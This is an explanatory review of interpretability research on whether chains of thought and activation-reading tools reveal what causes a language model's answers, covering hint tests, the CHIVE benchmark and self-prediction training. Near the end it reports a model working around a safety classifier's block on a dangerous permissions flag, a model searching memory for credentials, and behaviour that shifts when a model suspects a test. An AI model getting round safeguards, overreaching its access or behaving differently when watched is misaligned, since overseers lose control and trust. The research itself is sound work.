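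Ablating the shared features as a group lowered the probability much more than ablating the same number of other active features. But across questions, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Some features with a large effect also had no counterpart in the written reasoning. The ablation result is also limited evidence about that reasoning, because it shows what the direct answer depends on, which the model gives without writing any reasoning.

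### Human readers and other kinds of explanation

Language models may be better than people at using an explanation to predict a model's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people on yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 0.05, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

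The improvement in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Confidence rose much more, which is the danger with explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. According to a participant's notes, they took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers, although the comparison didn't determine the model's answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question.

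The choice of questions also mattered here. When language models wrote the variations, people's accuracy changed by between −2 and 1 points. When Hong and Roth made controlled changes, such as adding a relevant fact or replacing a key term, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. Two language models doing the same kind of task gained far more, about 30 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Language models' scores are therefore a poor guide to what people learn from an explanation.

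A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of a text that most affect an answer. The attribution method alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes, so its results are causal evidence. Hong and Roth turned the results into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A language model then used each explanation to predict the answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

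| Explanation given to the observer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by another model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Chains of thought were the most useful explanations for prediction, although nobody had tested whether they named the causes of the answers. The most influential word had passed a causal test, but it was almost useless for predicting anything else.

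Much of the information in the chains of thought was about the passage. In one example, the chain of thought noted that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have pointed out. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when that office was founded. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the average improvement was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0 points for Llama itself. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit didn't depend on which model's reasoning the observer read.

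### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the text discloses every important causal factor, and the steps follow sound standards such as logic. They don't require the chain to describe every internal computation.

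They are also concerned about how people use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers that involve them. In 21.7 percent of the papers, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

Critics reply that this standard is too demanding for many purposes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers can monitor a model without a full account of every decision. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that require memory or planning. A reader can learn a lot about the work done on a scratchpad, even if some of the work happened elsewhere.

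The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but checking them further before treating them as explanations. They accept Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable rate of omission a serious risk. The dispute is partly about definitions, because a text that Zaman and Srivastava would call faithful but incomplete fails one of Barez and colleagues' four conditions. The right standard depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer looking for a mistake in a calculation needs to know that the model used the written steps, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know that the text hasn't left anything out.

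The strongest argument for trusting a chain of thought concerns tasks that a model can't do without one. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from questions a model could answer immediately, so it could write any justification. If the model needs the written steps, the text has to contain the reasoning that produces the answer. On such tasks, their monitors caught nearly everything they were meant to detect.

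Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether this reassurance extends to every influence on the answer. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. For each fact, they sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with the fact in the prompt and as many without it, and calculated

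minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of correct diagnoses with and without the fact. If the rates were 50 and 40 percent, at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses made with the fact would owe something to it. A text that names the main influences should then cite the fact at least that often.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses, and a field labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its reasoning. It similarly left out sex and age in a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses. Its reasoning can't be a justification for answers it had already reached, because it couldn't reach them without reasoning.

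Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the two thyroid facts affected the diagnosis directly, without changing the written reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without seeing one of the facts and found the earliest point at which its answer had settled. They then inserted the fact into the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and asked for an immediate answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine field. Both facts therefore affected the diagnosis mainly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them.

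The method works only on averages, so it can't show whether a fact influenced a particular diagnosis. A model could also get a perfect score by citing every fact every time. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and the tests gave no model an incentive to hide anything. Still, the result narrows the claim that reasoning is informative when it is necessary. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become a reliable guide to a consideration only when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it. A long calculation would meet this condition, but a slight shift in how a model weighs a patient's symptoms would not.

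## Whether tools that read activations help predict the effect of a change

A model's written reasoning can leave out facts that shaped its answer, so auditors also look for causes in its activations, with tools that turn them into readable text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares three such tools on the causal question of whether a particular edit to the prompt will change the model's behavior.

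### A test built from measured edits

The comparison required many natural behaviors whose causes someone had tested. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce them in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another language model reads the responses, flags an unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
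3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and uses the same question to measure how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards low-scoring investigations.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

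| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting a range had overridden Gemma's arithmetic, which fits the numbers well. But it also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to find bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they don't use them as ground truth.

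Karvonen and colleagues use the measured outcomes instead. A claim that an edit changes the behavior counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. Results in between, such as the one for finding bugs, are excluded. With 30 responses before and after an edit, the standard deviation of the difference is at most 13 points, so chance would rarely produce a change of 50. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing. After removing vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

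### Three ways to read an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one on a mixture of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. The ability to predict this text makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, in which case the user learns nothing they couldn't have learned from the prompt.

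A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both starting as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimizes the average of

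‖h − R(z)‖²

The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The objective rewards texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, true or not. Before this training, the verbalizer learns from another model's guesses about what a language model might be processing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in their own descriptions and put more trust in themes that recur across several tokens.

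Some of the descriptions have passed causal tests. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That test involved an intervention, but CHIVE measures what an agent can learn from the descriptions alone.

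The third tool was an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token with their existing labels.

### No improvement over the transcript

A predicting agent read a transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also query one of the tools up to five times. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agents edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table shows AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, with three language models as the agent.

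| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result in several ways. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, but the change in Opus's AUROC stayed between −0.012 and 0.004. Claude Fable 5 optimized each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the autoencoder's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. They also restored the claims they had filtered out and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and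 without written reasoning. With reasoning, the transcript alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, which might have left little room for improvement. But when they kept only the claims the agent had been unsure about, the transcript gave 0.78 and the tools still added nothing.

### Causes and effects without the link between them

The tool outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but they almost never connected the two. For 479 true claims, a language model checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link, and found that they did for only 3. Checking every token in the transcripts, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised the share from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

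For the randomNum error, one description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent predict that renaming the parameters would matter. But the description would fit just as well if Gemma had recognized a familiar formula and would have made the same mistake whatever the parameters were called. The agent could only guess whether this was the case, but renaming the parameters to a and b rules it out.

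Weaker clues were more common. The autoencoder's descriptions contained some support for the link for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. On their own, these clues predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for an agent reading the transcript. Adding them to that agent's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information already in the transcript.

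The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. Opus may have treated the absence of a stated link as evidence that there was none.

The autoencoder's descriptions improved the agent's predictions in some cases and worsened them in others. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter. But changing it eliminated the behavior. In another case, Gemma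 misexplained some decompiled code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated a stock phrase about preventing compiler optimization and never mentioned the decompiler. The agent correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code, and raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. Guo and colleagues proved that recorded activations don't determine the effect of an edit, which would fit the first possibility. But their proof concerns edits to activations, whereas CHIVE edits prompts, and an agent can also use general knowledge of how language models behave.

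### Where the tools might still help

The same kinds of tools had done better in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and an agent has to discover it. In the game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the root cause of the behavior without seeing the training data, but SAEs didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training leaves unusual concepts in the activations, so an agent can look for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is normally an ordinary part of the prompt.

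The behaviors in CHIVE are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and anyone who can run the model can test the edits directly. In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, says that the test is fair and that the result counts against the tools. But he had expected the tools to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hard. For example, a model may refrain from serious harm because it suspects a test, and checking this would require a convincing scenario in which the model could kill someone, which is difficult to build.

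Defenders of the tools also argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case and model, the cause appeared among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the result weakens the claim that these hypotheses required access to activations.

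### What a system card can claim

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on how it tested the model, describes a session in which a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model then planned to leave a place where the user could add the flag. Descriptions of its activations included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", and the card reports that the model "views its workaround as legitimate".

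Karvonen and colleagues argue that statements about what a model "viewed" or "knew" often imply a counterfactual. For example, learning that a model regarded a workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if it would have held back had it thought otherwise. One could test this by stating in the prompt that workarounds are forbidden and checking whether the model still attempts one. Timing also matters, because signs of deception after an action may reflect recognition of what happened rather than an earlier intention. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as "suggestive evidence" until they are tested. They also want system cards to distinguish what the tools revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

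Anthropic's steering experiments show that reading activations can mislead someone trying to predict the effect of a change. In another session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening that feature reduced the search, because the model more often recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing it also reduced the search, but in this case the model used ordinary methods and never considered looking in memory. Someone who knew only that the feature had been active couldn't have predicted both results.

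Experiments can also support a claim about what a model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions suggesting Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test became rarer, or at least no more common, when they made the test prompts more realistic. This is evidence that the descriptions track the suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changes behavior. Anthropic found evidence of that effect by steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from representations of being tested, which moderately increased the model's misaligned behavior.

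### Teaching models to predict their own behavior

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. For each claim, the model saw one of its own transcripts and a proposed edit, and learned to predict whether the edit would change its behavior.

They then tested both models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In each case the model had given the answer that a hint suggested, and it had to predict whether removing the hint would change that answer. Removing the hint changed the answer in half of the cases. The accuracies below follow from the published true and false positive rates.

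| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost every time and the large one rarely did. After training, the large model still tended to answer no, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. They scored slightly higher than Opus when the test included the vaguer claims, so the transcripts contained predictive information that Opus hadn't used.

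This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when the models swapped roles. Both models could apparently learn the patterns from examples, without special access to the computation behind them.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, the trained small model cited the user's opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82 percent of cases where it hadn't. The large model's accuracy at deciding when to cite a hint rose from 59 to 68 percent. The trained explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits, but stronger ones did worse with the explanations than with the transcript alone. The explanations confidently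 named specific edits that would change the behavior, and they were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped observers, but they studied decisions about structured records, not odd behavior in open-ended conversations.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead used the results of interpretability methods as ground truth. In one task, a model learned to reproduce the labels of SAE features. In two other tasks, which had causal answers, the model had to predict how activation patching or removing a hint would change an output. The table shows how often it predicted Qwen3-8B's result exactly.

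| Model making the prediction | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to privileged access to its own internals, but there may be simpler reasons. In the patching task, the predicting model receives an activation from Qwen as input, which may be easier for another copy of Qwen to interpret. Similarity between models did matter for the feature labels, where Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. In the hint task, a trained copy of Qwen might just work out what it would answer without the hint, which is harder for a model with different knowledge.

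Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models and don't know why they found no such advantage. They suggest the effect may be fragile, or that models need more examples before it appears on such varied behavior. Li and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings people should always check a model's descriptions of itself against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model.
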